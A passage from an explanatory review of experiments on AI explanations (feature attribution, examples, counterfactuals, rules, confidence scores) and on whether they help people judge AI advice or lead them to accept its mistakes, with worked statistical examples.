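The i terms are constants and the e terms are whatever the equations leave unexplained. The coefficient c is the total effect of literacy, and c′ is its direct effect, which compares people who have the same mental-model score. Putting the second equation into the third gives literacy a coefficient of c′ + ab, so that

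c = c′ + ab

The product ab is the indirect effect of literacy on compliance, the part that passes through the mental model. Here a is how much literacy changes the mental model, and b is how much the mental model changes compliance.

The path model also included the type of explanation, coded 0 for the chart and 1 for the overlay. The estimates below are standardised, so each is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.

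| Path | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Literacy to mental model (a) | 0.271 |
| Mental model to compliance (b) | 0.200 |
| Literacy directly to compliance (c′) | −0.190 |
| Explanation type to mental model | 0.018 (not significant) |
| Explanation type to compliance | −0.120 |

The indirect effect of literacy is 0.271 × 0.200, or about +0.054. The total effect is −0.190 + 0.054, or about −0.136.

Participants whose AI literacy was one standard deviation higher tended to rate their understanding of the AI 0.271 standard deviations higher, and this difference went with answers slightly closer to the AI's. But among participants who rated their understanding equally, the more literate ones tended to give answers further from the AI's. This tendency away from the AI was more than three times as strong as the one towards it, so more literate participants followed the AI less overall.

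Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation, because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In ordinary mediation, adjusting for the mediator shrinks the coefficient for the cause, but here the coefficient grows in magnitude, from −0.136 to −0.190. An older procedure by Baron and Kenny, which MacKinnon and colleagues describe as the most widely used, requires the coefficient to shrink, so it would not have detected this pattern. If the two effects had been equally strong, they would have cancelled out, and a researcher who looked only at literacy and compliance would have found no relationship.

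Kühl and colleagues do not report a test of the indirect effect, but their unstandardised estimates are enough for a rough one. These are 0.096 for path a, with a standard error of 0.019, and 0.463 for path b, with a standard error of 0.124. The usual formula for the standard error of the product is

√(a² × SE(b)² + b² × SE(a)²)

This gives an indirect effect of 0.044 with a standard error of 0.015. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that confidence intervals based on this formula are often inaccurate, but the estimate is about three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

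The effects are small in practical terms. If the unstandardised estimates are in years, as they appear to be, each extra point of literacy is associated with answers about 0.11 years further from the AI's. Scores on the combined scale can differ by at most eight points, so the answers of the least and most literate participants would differ by about 0.9 years in their distance from the AI's.

Kühl and colleagues suggest that the direct effect is negative because people who know more about AI are more aware of its imperfections and so prefer their own judgment, which they connect with algorithm aversion. That may be right, but the path model does not include a measure of what participants believed about the AI's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had watched an algorithm perform, which is different from knowing in general that AI makes errors. More AI-literate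 participants may also have been more confident in their own guesses, or better at guessing.

### Why the model does not show how explanations work

In their abstract, Kühl and colleagues claim that mental models mediate the effects of both explanations and literacy on compliance. The path model can't support the claim about explanations. Its explanation variable compares the overlay with the chart, rather than an explanation with no explanation. The path from this variable to the mental model is 0.018, so its indirect effect on compliance is practically zero (0.018 × 0.200, or about 0.004). Any difference in compliance between the two displays does not seem to result from a difference in felt understanding.

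The researchers have evidence that ratings rose when explanations appeared, and that people with higher ratings gave answers closer to the AI's. This doesn't establish that explanations changed people's answers by changing their mental models, because the people whose ratings rose may not be the ones who moved towards the AI's answers. To find out, the researchers would have to compare people who saw an explanation with similar people who did not. Comparing each participant's change in ratings with their change in distance from the AI's answers would be a better test than the current one, although it would still mix the effect of explanations with that of practice.

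It is also unclear whether the two displays differed in their effect on compliance. The path of −0.120 means that the overlay group stayed further from the AI than the chart group, by about 0.4 years if the estimate is in years. This difference is statistically significant in the path model, which adjusts for literacy and mental-model scores, but not in the direct comparison of the two groups, which does not adjust for them. The result needs to be replicated before designers use it as a reason to choose charts over overlays.

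The gap in knowledge extends beyond this experiment. In the systematic review *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Peters (2026) finds that the causal chain from explanations through users' perceptions to real outcomes is still unclear.

### What mediation assumes

The claim about literacy has better support than the claim about explanations, because the model at least contains the right variables. But the formula c = c′ + ab describes causal effects only if several assumptions hold, and the experiment did not test most of them.

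One assumption is that the mediator causes the outcome, not the reverse. Kühl and colleagues gave the second questionnaire after the explanation stage. A participant whose guesses were repeatedly close to the AI's could have concluded that she understood how the AI worked. In that case, closeness to the AI would have raised her mental-model score, and path b would describe the effect in the wrong direction.

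Another assumption is that nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome. A person who likes technology may feel that she understands the AI and also be happy to follow it, even if her feeling of understanding does not affect whether she follows it. MacKinnon and Pirlott (2014), in *Statistical Approaches for Enhancing Causal Interpretation of the M to Y Relation*, stress that inferring a causal effect of the mediator is harder than most researchers realise. Randomly assigning people to a chart or an overlay would not remove this problem, because it would not randomise how well they feel they understand the AI.

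The researchers measured AI literacy rather than assigning it, so people with high and low scores may also differ in age, education or confidence. Path a also relies on self-ratings of both literacy and felt understanding. Some people tend to choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would make the two look more closely related than they are.

The simple formula further assumes that felt understanding has the same effect on compliance at every level of literacy. When Kühl and colleagues split the sample by literacy, the path from mental model to compliance was significant in both halves. They report only significance levels for this analysis, so the two effects could differ in size. The formula also assumes that the mediator is measured without error. The high alphas support this assumption, but only if felt understanding is what the researchers want to measure.

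MacKinnon and colleagues describe a stronger design that uses two experiments, with an example from 1974. In the first experiment, white participants interviewed either a black or a white job applicant, who was working with the researchers. Interviews with black applicants were shorter and more distant, and the interviewers made more speech errors. In the second, trained interviewers treated white participants the way either the black or the white applicants had been treated. Participants treated like the black applicants performed worse and were more nervous. The first experiment showed that race affected how interviewers behaved, and the second showed that this behavior affected performance.

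The same approach would suit the age task. Researchers could randomly assign people to a short course on AI and test whether it changed their mental models. In a second experiment, they could teach some participants how the network makes its estimates and where it fails, teach the rest something irrelevant, and compare how both groups use its advice. MacKinnon and colleagues note that manipulating the mediator is usually the hard part. Teaching people about the network might also change their interest in it or their confidence, which would again make the cause uncertain.

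### The finding about users with low literacy

Kühl and colleagues also report that explanations did not affect compliance among participants with low AI literacy. They suggest that these participants did not know what to do with the explanations, and call for explanations personalised to the user. But the analysis again compared only the chart with the overlay, so it could not show whether either display made these participants follow the AI more than they would have with neither.

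Even the narrower result is uncertain. The researchers classified 228 people as having low literacy, because they rated both their skill and their use of AI at 2 or below, and 333 as having high literacy. These add up to 561, so they include the controls, who saw neither display and can't be used to compare the two. If literacy was spread evenly across the groups, about 179 people with low literacy and 262 with high literacy saw an explanation.

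The effect of explanation type on compliance in the whole model was 2.6 standard errors from zero. If the effect were the same size at both levels of literacy, the expected result would be about 1.7 standard errors from zero for low literacy and 2.0 for high literacy, because each half has fewer people. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so a researcher would expect roughly what Kühl and colleagues saw, a significant effect in one half and not in the other, even if literacy made no difference. To show that literacy did make a difference, they would have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

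### Whether following the AI helped

The researchers do not report how accurate participants were, so it is unclear whether moving closer to the AI improved their guesses. On average it probably did, since few people can guess a stranger's age to within three years. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, people without an AI were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw its estimates were wrong by 8.4. The AI alone was wrong by 8.5 years. (Its errors were much larger than 2.9 years partly because the photos covered the whole age range, and errors tend to be larger for older people.)

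That average includes cases in which the AI made people's guesses worse. Chu and colleagues grouped guesses by whether the person and the AI did better or worse than the overall average error. Showing the AI's estimate reduced the error by an estimated 2.3 years when the person did badly and the AI did well, but increased it by 1.1 years when the person did well and the AI did badly. The overlay did not clearly change either result.

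A score based on distance from the AI's estimates can't separate these cases. Suppose the AI estimates an age of 40 for two people who are 41 and 31. One participant answers 40 and 32, accepting the good estimate and rejecting the bad one. Another answers 36 both times. Both participants' answers differ from the AI's by four years on average, so they get the same compliance score, but the first participant is wrong by one year on average and the second by five.

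In the experiment by Kühl and colleagues, participants with higher AI literacy made guesses that were further from the AI's estimates overall. They may have rejected mainly its worst estimates, or they may have given less weight to all of them, in which case their literacy probably made their guesses worse. Comparing their guesses with the true ages would show which happened.

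## How different types of explanation compare

The age-guessing experiment directly compared a probability chart with an image overlay and found no clear difference. There are many other ways to explain a recommendation, and an invented loan application shows how the main types differ. The applicant earns £24,000 a year and has missed two repayments on earlier loans. The bank's AI uses these two facts to score her from 0 to 100, and it recommends approval at 50 or above. She scores 20, so the AI recommends rejection. The average applicant scores 70. A loan officer makes the final decision.

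| Type | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Missed repayments lowered the score by 35 points and income lowered it by 15 |
| Similar examples | The three most similar past applicants, with the AI's recommendation for each |
| Counterfactual | The AI would recommend approval if she earned £39,000, or if she had missed no repayments |
| Rule | If an applicant has missed two or more repayments and earns less than £39,000, the AI recommends rejection |
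| Confidence | The AI is 80 per cent confident in the rejection |

A language model could also put any of these into sentences, which changes how the explanation reads as well as what it contains.

### Feature attribution with LIME and SHAP

LIME, the method behind the overlay in the age-guessing experiment, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the AI's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Suppose the applicant would score 24 with £2,000 more income, 16 with £2,000 less, and 40 with one fewer missed repayment. This formula fits all three:

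score ≈ 20 + 2 × (extra income in £1,000s) + 20 × (missed repayments removed)

The 2 and the 20 are the attributions. They describe the AI's behaviour only for applicants similar to this one. For someone who earns £34,000 and has missed no repayments, the formula predicts a score of 80, but the AI might give 70 because income affects its scores less when an applicant has always repaid on time.

SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The average score is 70. If the software keeps the applicant's income but fills in repayment records from other applicants, the score averages 60. If it keeps only her repayment record, the score averages 40. With both facts, her score is 20. The amount each fact changes the score depends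 on which one the software adds first, so SHAP averages the changes over the possible orders.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of missed repayments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 70 = −10 | 20 − 60 = −40 |
| Repayments first | 20 − 40 = −20 | 40 − 70 = −30 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −15 | −35 |

The two SHAP values add up to −50, which is the gap between 70 and 20. For any number of features n, the value for feature i is

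φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of other features, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average score when the software keeps only the features in S. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The loan data in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) had 11 features, which makes 2,048 possible sets, so software usually estimates the values or uses a faster method.

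LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same decision without either being wrong, because LIME estimates how the score would change if the applicant were slightly different, while SHAP measures how she differs from the average applicant.

Either method could help the officer catch an error in the data. Suppose she discovers that the missed repayments belong to another customer with the same name. The attribution shows that those repayments account for most of the low score, so she has good reason to overrule the rejection. But an attribution doesn't show whether 35 points is a fair penalty for two missed repayments. It also leaves out any information the AI wasn't given, such as a better-paid job that starts next month.

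### Examples, counterfactuals, rules and confidence

To find similar examples, software measures the distance between applicants. It divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation so that pounds and missed repayments are on a common scale:

distance = √[ (income difference / SD of income)² + (repayment difference / SD of repayments)² ]

If the standard deviations are £10,000 for income and 1 for missed repayments, a past applicant who earned £26,000 and missed two repayments is 0.2 away. One who earned £24,000 and missed one repayment is 1.0 away, so the software would choose the first. If the bank's records show that the closest applicants later repaid in full, the officer has a reason to doubt the rejection. However, Cau and Spano showed participants the AI's prediction for each similar applicant, not whether the applicant repaid. If an AI wrongly rejects everyone of a certain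 kind, showing the officer three similar applicants it also rejected will seem to support its mistake. The officer also has to guess from the examples which features mattered.

To produce a counterfactual, software searches for changed versions of the application that the AI would approve. DiCE, the tool Cau and Spano used, looks for several that differ from one another. If one of them changes only the applicant's postcode, the officer learns that the AI depends on something she may consider irrelevant. But a counterfactual shows only what the AI would recommend, not whether earning £39,000 would make the applicant more likely to repay.

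Rules come from a method called Anchors, which looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the AI's recommendation the same in, for example, 95 per cent of cases, even when other features vary. Among such rules, it prefers those that apply to more people. A rule can show that the AI's reasoning is crude, such as when it treats a missed phone bill like a missed mortgage payment. The 95 per cent measures how often the AI gives the same recommendation when the conditions are met, but people can easily misread it as how often the recommendation is right.

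A confidence score is usually based on the AI's own probabilities. If the AI consists of 100 decision trees and 80 of them vote to reject, the screen might show 80 per cent. That score is well calibrated if about 80 in 100 such recommendations are correct. The officer can use a low score to spot a close call, but the score doesn't explain the recommendation, and the AI can be wrong even when the score is high.

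### Two meta-analyses of performance

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles on classification tasks ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles. Both report standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

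| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | Haag (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.59 [0.39, 0.79] | 0.52 [0.28, 0.76] |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.07 [−0.15, 0.30] | 0.09 [0.01, 0.16] |

The second row isolates the effect of adding explanations. Schemmer and colleagues found no significant effect with 999 observations, while Haag found a small one with 7,706 participants. The estimates are almost the same, and the larger sample mainly narrowed the interval. The results aren't independent, because Haag's data overlap with the earlier set.

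In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), the standard deviation of accuracy was about 11 percentage points. At that spread, an effect of 0.09 is about one extra correct decision in 100, and an effect of 0.52 is nearly six. Most of the benefit of AI with explanations seems to come from the AI rather than the explanations.

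Even the estimate of one extra decision may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises when, for example, researchers exclude participants afterwards or don't report how they assigned people to groups. Explanations had an effect of 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in studies at low risk, compared with 0.28 in studies at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

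The results behind the average also vary widely. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations might noticeably harm or help. In Haag's larger set, a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first differed significantly from zero, but the other two estimates are much less precise, so this doesn't show that feature attribution works best. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. The groups are also broad, and the counterfactual group includes rules from Anchors.

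The two meta-analyses also treat confidence differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted some displays of confidence as explanations, while some of Haag's "AI alone" groups saw a confidence score. An experiment that added a confidence score to a bare recommendation could therefore count as a test of explanations in one meta-analysis but not the other.

Both meta-analyses measured the accuracy of final decisions, not whether people followed the AI's recommendations. Accuracy can stay the same even when people follow more recommendations, if the gain from accepting more correct ones cancels out the loss from accepting more wrong ones. An effect near zero could reflect this trade-off, or it could mean that people ignored the explanations.

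### An experiment in which following did not rise

Alufaisan and colleagues measured whether people followed the AI's predictions. They recruited 300 people online and gave each 50 decisions on one of two tasks. Half used census data to predict whether a person earned a high or a low income, with an AI that was right about 84 per cent of the time. The others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, with an AI that was right about 69 per cent of the time. Within each task, one group had no AI, one saw its predictions, and one also saw a rule from Anchors explaining each prediction. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

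The researchers expected people who saw the rules to follow the AI more, as measured by agreement rate, but found no evidence that they did. People agreed with the AI's correct predictions more often than its wrong ones, with or without the rules. The rules did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Behaviour hardly changed, but 34 of the 100 people who saw rules mentioned using the AI when asked how they had made their decisions, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only its predictions. Perhaps the rules made the AI more noticeable without making it more persuasive.

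The experiment could have missed a small effect. The researchers argue that their sample was large enough, which is true for the medium-sized effects they had planned for. But detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations four times out of five would take about 1,900 people in each group, and few experiments on explanations are close to that size. We should therefore expect most such experiments to show no significant difference, even if explanations help slightly.

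### Four types of explanation for loans

Cau and Spano compared types of explanation within a single task, so differences between experiments could not distort the comparison. After eight practice cases with feedback, 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83 per cent. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: SHAP values, similar applicants, counterfactuals or a rule.

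Cau and Spano expected SHAP values to lead to the most accurate decisions, but found no such advantage. Counterfactuals came closest to a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, with a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers had set the threshold at 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons found no difference between any two groups. The abstract nevertheless reports that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. The researchers also name the group without AI as their baseline, so the estimated effect of counterfactuals may include the benefit of the AI's recommendation.

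A follow-up analysis separated right recommendations from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people who saw counterfactuals had about 2.4 times the odds of deciding correctly (a coefficient of 0.87 on the log-odds scale). When the AI was right, the coefficient was 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84), which is practically no difference. If that pattern also held against a group with the AI alone, counterfactuals would come close to what designers want, because people would accept fewer wrong recommendations and just as many right ones. However, the researchers had no prior hypothesis about this pattern, and it rests on about 48 people who each judged three wrong recommendations. The same people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP group rated SHAP values, so the explanations people find clearest may not help them most.

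The AI's confidence was associated with a larger difference in how often participants followed its recommendations. They agreed with 84 per cent of high-confidence recommendations and 61 per cent of low-confidence ones (averages of the rates Cau and Spano give for each application). Reliance on the AI may not explain all of this gap, because the two kinds of recommendation concerned different applications, and an AI is often most confident about clear-cut cases that people would judge the same way on their own.

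The confidence figure was also a poor guide to accuracy in this experiment. Cau and Spano deliberately included many errors, and only two of the four high-confidence recommendations were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. As a result, 85 per cent of participants accepted a confident approval that was wrong, while only 44 per cent accepted a hesitant rejection that was right. If the AI had been well calibrated, following its confident recommendations more often would have helped participants.

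Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying hard thinking. High and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the decisions, although the researchers had expected high scorers to make better use of explanations. Earlier studies of music recommendations and nutrition advice had found differences, and Cau and Spano suggest that a loan application with 11 unfamiliar details may have been demanding enough to hide them. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last.

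### Three types of explanation for mushrooms

Similar examples, which had no measurable effect on loan decisions, did best when people had to judge wild mushrooms. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, gave 501 people an AI that classified mushrooms from photographs. Outside an experiment, trusting a wrong classification could be fatal. The researchers compared three types of explanation:

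- Heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM highlighted the parts of the photo that most influenced the classification.
- Nearest-neighbour examples showed similar photos.
- Concepts from "network dissection", which links units inside a neural network to things people can name, such as a colour or a texture, described what the AI had picked up.

Examples improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one, which would explain the variation. If the AI wrongly calls a mushroom edible and the example photos show a differently shaped cap, a picker can see the mismatch. But if the photos happen to look like her mushroom, they may reassure her that it is edible.

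The researchers concluded that heat maps may be less useful to ordinary users than many people expect. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, had reported that a more detailed version of these images helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. But choosing between two networks is a different task from judging one classification. A heat map that highlights the background may show that a network is weak, but a good network's heat map can highlight the right part of a mushroom even when the network names the wrong species.

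The team, which also ran a mushroom experiment that taught some participants about AI, is more positive in *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, its overview of three studies. The overview concludes that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust and better decisions.

### How task, AI accuracy and display change the result

The results for loans and mushrooms may differ partly because people can compare two photographs at a glance, while comparing a loan application with three similar ones means reading 33 further entries in a table. Haag interprets the mixed results through cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. That is plausible, but almost any result can be attributed to good or bad fit afterwards. The theory would be more useful if researchers used it before an experiment to predict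 which type of explanation would help.

The task also determines whether people know anything that the AI doesn't. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants saw the same facts about each person that the AI used, and most were probably not experts in income or crime. A rule that repeated some of those facts did little to help them check the prediction. A loan officer who has met the applicant, or can phone her employer, might find the same rule more useful.

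The accuracy of the AI limits how much people can gain by following it. People predicting whether defendants would reoffend were right 64 per cent of the time without AI. Copying every AI prediction would have raised this to about 69 per cent, so they could improve only slightly unless they spotted the AI's mistakes. On the census task, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time, and its predictions clearly improved people's accuracy.

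AI accuracy also changes what a rise in following does to performance. If explanations make people follow right and wrong recommendations more often by the same amount d, and each decision has two options, then

change in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

where p is the share of recommendations that are right. A rise of 10 percentage points in following would add 6.8 points of accuracy with the census AI and 3.8 with the reoffending AI. In the loan experiment, where five of the eight recommendations were right, it would add 2.5. With an AI that was right half the time it would add nothing, and below that it would do harm. Explanations could thus have the same effect on behaviour in every experiment and still seem to work in some and fail in others.

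Even within one type of explanation, the information shown can matter. The loan experiment presented similar applicants and counterfactuals in nearly the same way, as tables of three people with the differences highlighted. But the counterfactuals were all versions of the applicant that would have received the opposite recommendation, while the similar applicants could have the same recommendation as the applicant. This might be why only the counterfactuals came close to improving decisions. Showing whether the similar applicants repaid their loans, instead of what the AI predicted for them, would have kept the type of explanation the same but given participants some evidence that did not come from the AI.

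## Why explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice

An explanation can change which mistakes people make even when it barely changes their average accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for such changes by separating cases where an AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Participants recruited online judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. The researchers chose items so that the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone. It got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions right. A comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the questions.

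Overall accuracy hardly changed. On the beer reviews, it was 89 per cent with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent when people also saw the words behind the AI's answer. These explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they lowered it on the beer reviews and the law-school questions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

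The book reviews don't fit that conclusion, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and participants learned after each review whether they had been correct. The researchers suggest that people noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less. The AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 questions, so the results depend on very few items, and a different eight reviews might have changed the pattern.

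Bansal and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem with a display that gave reasons for the AI's two most likely answers, instead of one, when its confidence was low. People agreed less with these uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. On a question with four options, someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer still has to find the right one.

### How more detail can hide a mistake

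In an experiment on apartment prices, seeing how a model worked made people worse at correcting its large errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. They had help from a model that predicted each price by multiplying facts about the apartment by fixed amounts and adding the results. The model used either two facts (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the whole formula or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the display could cause differences between the groups.

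In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which suggests that they understood it. But they did not follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. In figures that Bansal and colleagues take from this work, the average error was $331,000 for people working alone, $232,000 for people with the model, and $200,000 for the model alone. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who saw a formula corrected these predictions less than people who saw only the predictions.

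To see how this could happen, suppose the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It predicts $1.75 million for an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 700 square feet. A participant who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. But a third bathroom adds little to a home for one or two people, and she is more likely to notice this when looking at the apartment than at the formula.

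Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information was distracting people. To test this, their last experiment showed some participants a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the model's errors less than those who didn't see it, but this difference almost disappeared among participants who got the message. In another experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. Both results are consistent with distraction, but the message may also have made people more cautious by warning them that the model could be wrong.

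These results suggest that explanations can harm decisions without persuading anyone, if they draw attention away from the evidence. Other researchers propose that explanations make the AI seem competent, shift responsibility to it, fail to make its errors surprising, or take too much effort to check. A direct test of any of these mechanisms has to change it and see whether people's decisions change too. Researchers have tested distraction and the effort of checking this way. In the studies of competence, responsibility and surprise described below, they measured what participants thought but did not vary it independently.

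### Perceived competence and shifted responsibility

A user who sees reasons for a recommendation may conclude that the AI is good at the task, or that the AI is responsible for the outcome instead of her. Either belief would give her less reason to look for mistakes. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), examined both possibilities with 200 people, who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them received AI advice, and 102 also saw a SHAP explanation of that advice. The AI was originally 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong. Participants did not learn whether their answers were correct.

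The researchers counted helpful switches, from a wrong first answer to correct advice, and harmful switches, from a right first answer to wrong advice. After the twelve judgments, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. A path model then gave these estimates, all statistically significant:

| Path | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Explanation to perceived transparency | 0.192 |
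| Perceived transparency directly to harmful switches | −0.255 |
| Perceived transparency to perceived competence | 0.796 |
| Perceived competence to harmful switches | 0.265 |
| Perceived transparency to the AI's responsibility | 0.664 |
| The AI's responsibility to harmful switches | 0.327 |

The indirect effect of perceived transparency on harmful switches is 0.211 through competence (0.796 × 0.265) and 0.217 through responsibility (0.664 × 0.327). Adding the direct effect of −0.255 gives a total of 0.173. Among people who thought the AI equally competent and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and overall they made more harmful switches.

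Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw explanations. The experiment therefore shows that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but the other paths compare people who already differed in their opinions of it. As in the age-guessing experiment, people also rated the AI after making their decisions, so following its advice may have shaped their ratings.

The effect of the explanations was much less clear. Based on a calculation from the paper's correlations, people who saw explanations made about 0.29 more harmful switches and 0.08 more helpful ones over the twelve cars. With 200 participants, neither difference is statistically significant. In a simple comparison, people who saw explanations also didn't rate the AI significantly higher for competence or responsibility. The evidence that transparency protects people is weak too. The link between perceived transparency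 and fewer harmful switches has a p-value of 0.045 and appears only after the model adjusts for competence and responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches.

The total effect of perceived transparency on helpful switches was 0.174, almost the same as its effect on harmful ones. People who felt they could see how the AI worked were more willing to switch in general, but no better at choosing when to do so. The researchers stress that competence and responsibility significantly predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. They suggest that correcting one's own mistake takes more effort than giving way to the AI. However, they did not report testing whether the two sets of paths differed. Helpful switches were also rarer, averaging 0.6 per person compared with 1.0 for harmful ones, which makes any relationship with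 them harder to detect.

The role of responsibility is also uncertain because telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same explanations and varying whether participants had to justify their decisions to someone afterwards.

### When a wrong score causes no surprise

A recruiter who expects a strong applicant to score highly should be surprised by a low score, and the surprise may make her look again. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues proposed that explanations would help by making wrong scores more surprising. They showed 218 people six applicants' CVs, with an algorithm's suitability score for each, and asked them to rate how well each applicant suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Three scores were accurate,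 meaning they matched the average ratings of six graduate students in occupational psychology. The other three were 40 per cent too low.

About half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, including work experience and final grade, had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one applicant had an above-average grade, but the chart showed that his grade had greatly lowered his score. A participant who compared the chart with the CV could have found the mistake.

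Participants recognised that something was wrong with the low scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by 14.7 points and from the wrong ones by 26.9 points. They also agreed less with the statement "The algorithm returned a value that I expected" when the score was wrong. In the researchers' mediation model, surprise accounted for 5.3 of the 12.3 extra points. Some of the rest might reflect disagreement that participants did not experience as surprise.

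In the study by Hunsicker and colleagues, people who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. Explanations made little difference when scores were accurate. The effect on wrong scores was small, with explanations accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in how far people moved from them. The finding also comes from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had written before the study that explanations might convince people instead of helping them understand. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the test of whether explanations made more difference for wrong scores than for accurate ones, but the published F statistic gives a value of about 0.007. That is still fairly strong evidence, but another team should repeat the test with this effect as its main hypothesis.

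The charts raised people's ratings of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5, and this feeling of understanding may have made them more willing to stay near a wrong score. Surprise does not explain the effect, because people found the wrong scores about equally surprising with and without explanations. Perceived competence doesn't explain it either, because people who saw the charts did not rate the algorithm as more competent or trust it more. This makes it harder to generalise Matschak and colleagues' finding that explanations work through perceived competence.

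Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may convince people, whatever it contains. But the content may have mattered too. The chart showed ratings of an applicant on five features, all lower than the CV justified, and someone who did not check these ratings against the CV might have believed them. Showing another group a chart with no information about the applicant would have helped separate these possibilities.

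### The cost of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because finding the mistake is not worth the effort. A simple formula shows when a check is worthwhile:

value of a check = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × gain from correcting it

Suppose an AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a check finds half of its errors and never leads the user to reject correct advice, and correcting an error gains her £1. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × £1, or 10p. If she values the effort of checking at 15p, she does better by accepting every recommendation, even though she knows that one in five is wrong. If an explanation reduces the effort to 4p, checking becomes worthwhile. Over 100 recommendations she would then catch 10 of the 20 errors and accept the other 10, gaining £10 for £4 of effort.

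The same formula shows how an explanation could do harm. Suppose checking costs 8p, so the user would normally do it. A detailed explanation then leads her to believe that the AI is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. A check now seems to be worth only 5p, so she stops checking, although the AI makes as many mistakes as before. She might also stop if she felt that the AI was responsible for half of the outcome and so counted only half of the £1. An explanation can make checking both easier and seemingly less necessary, and its overall effect depends on which of these effects is larger.

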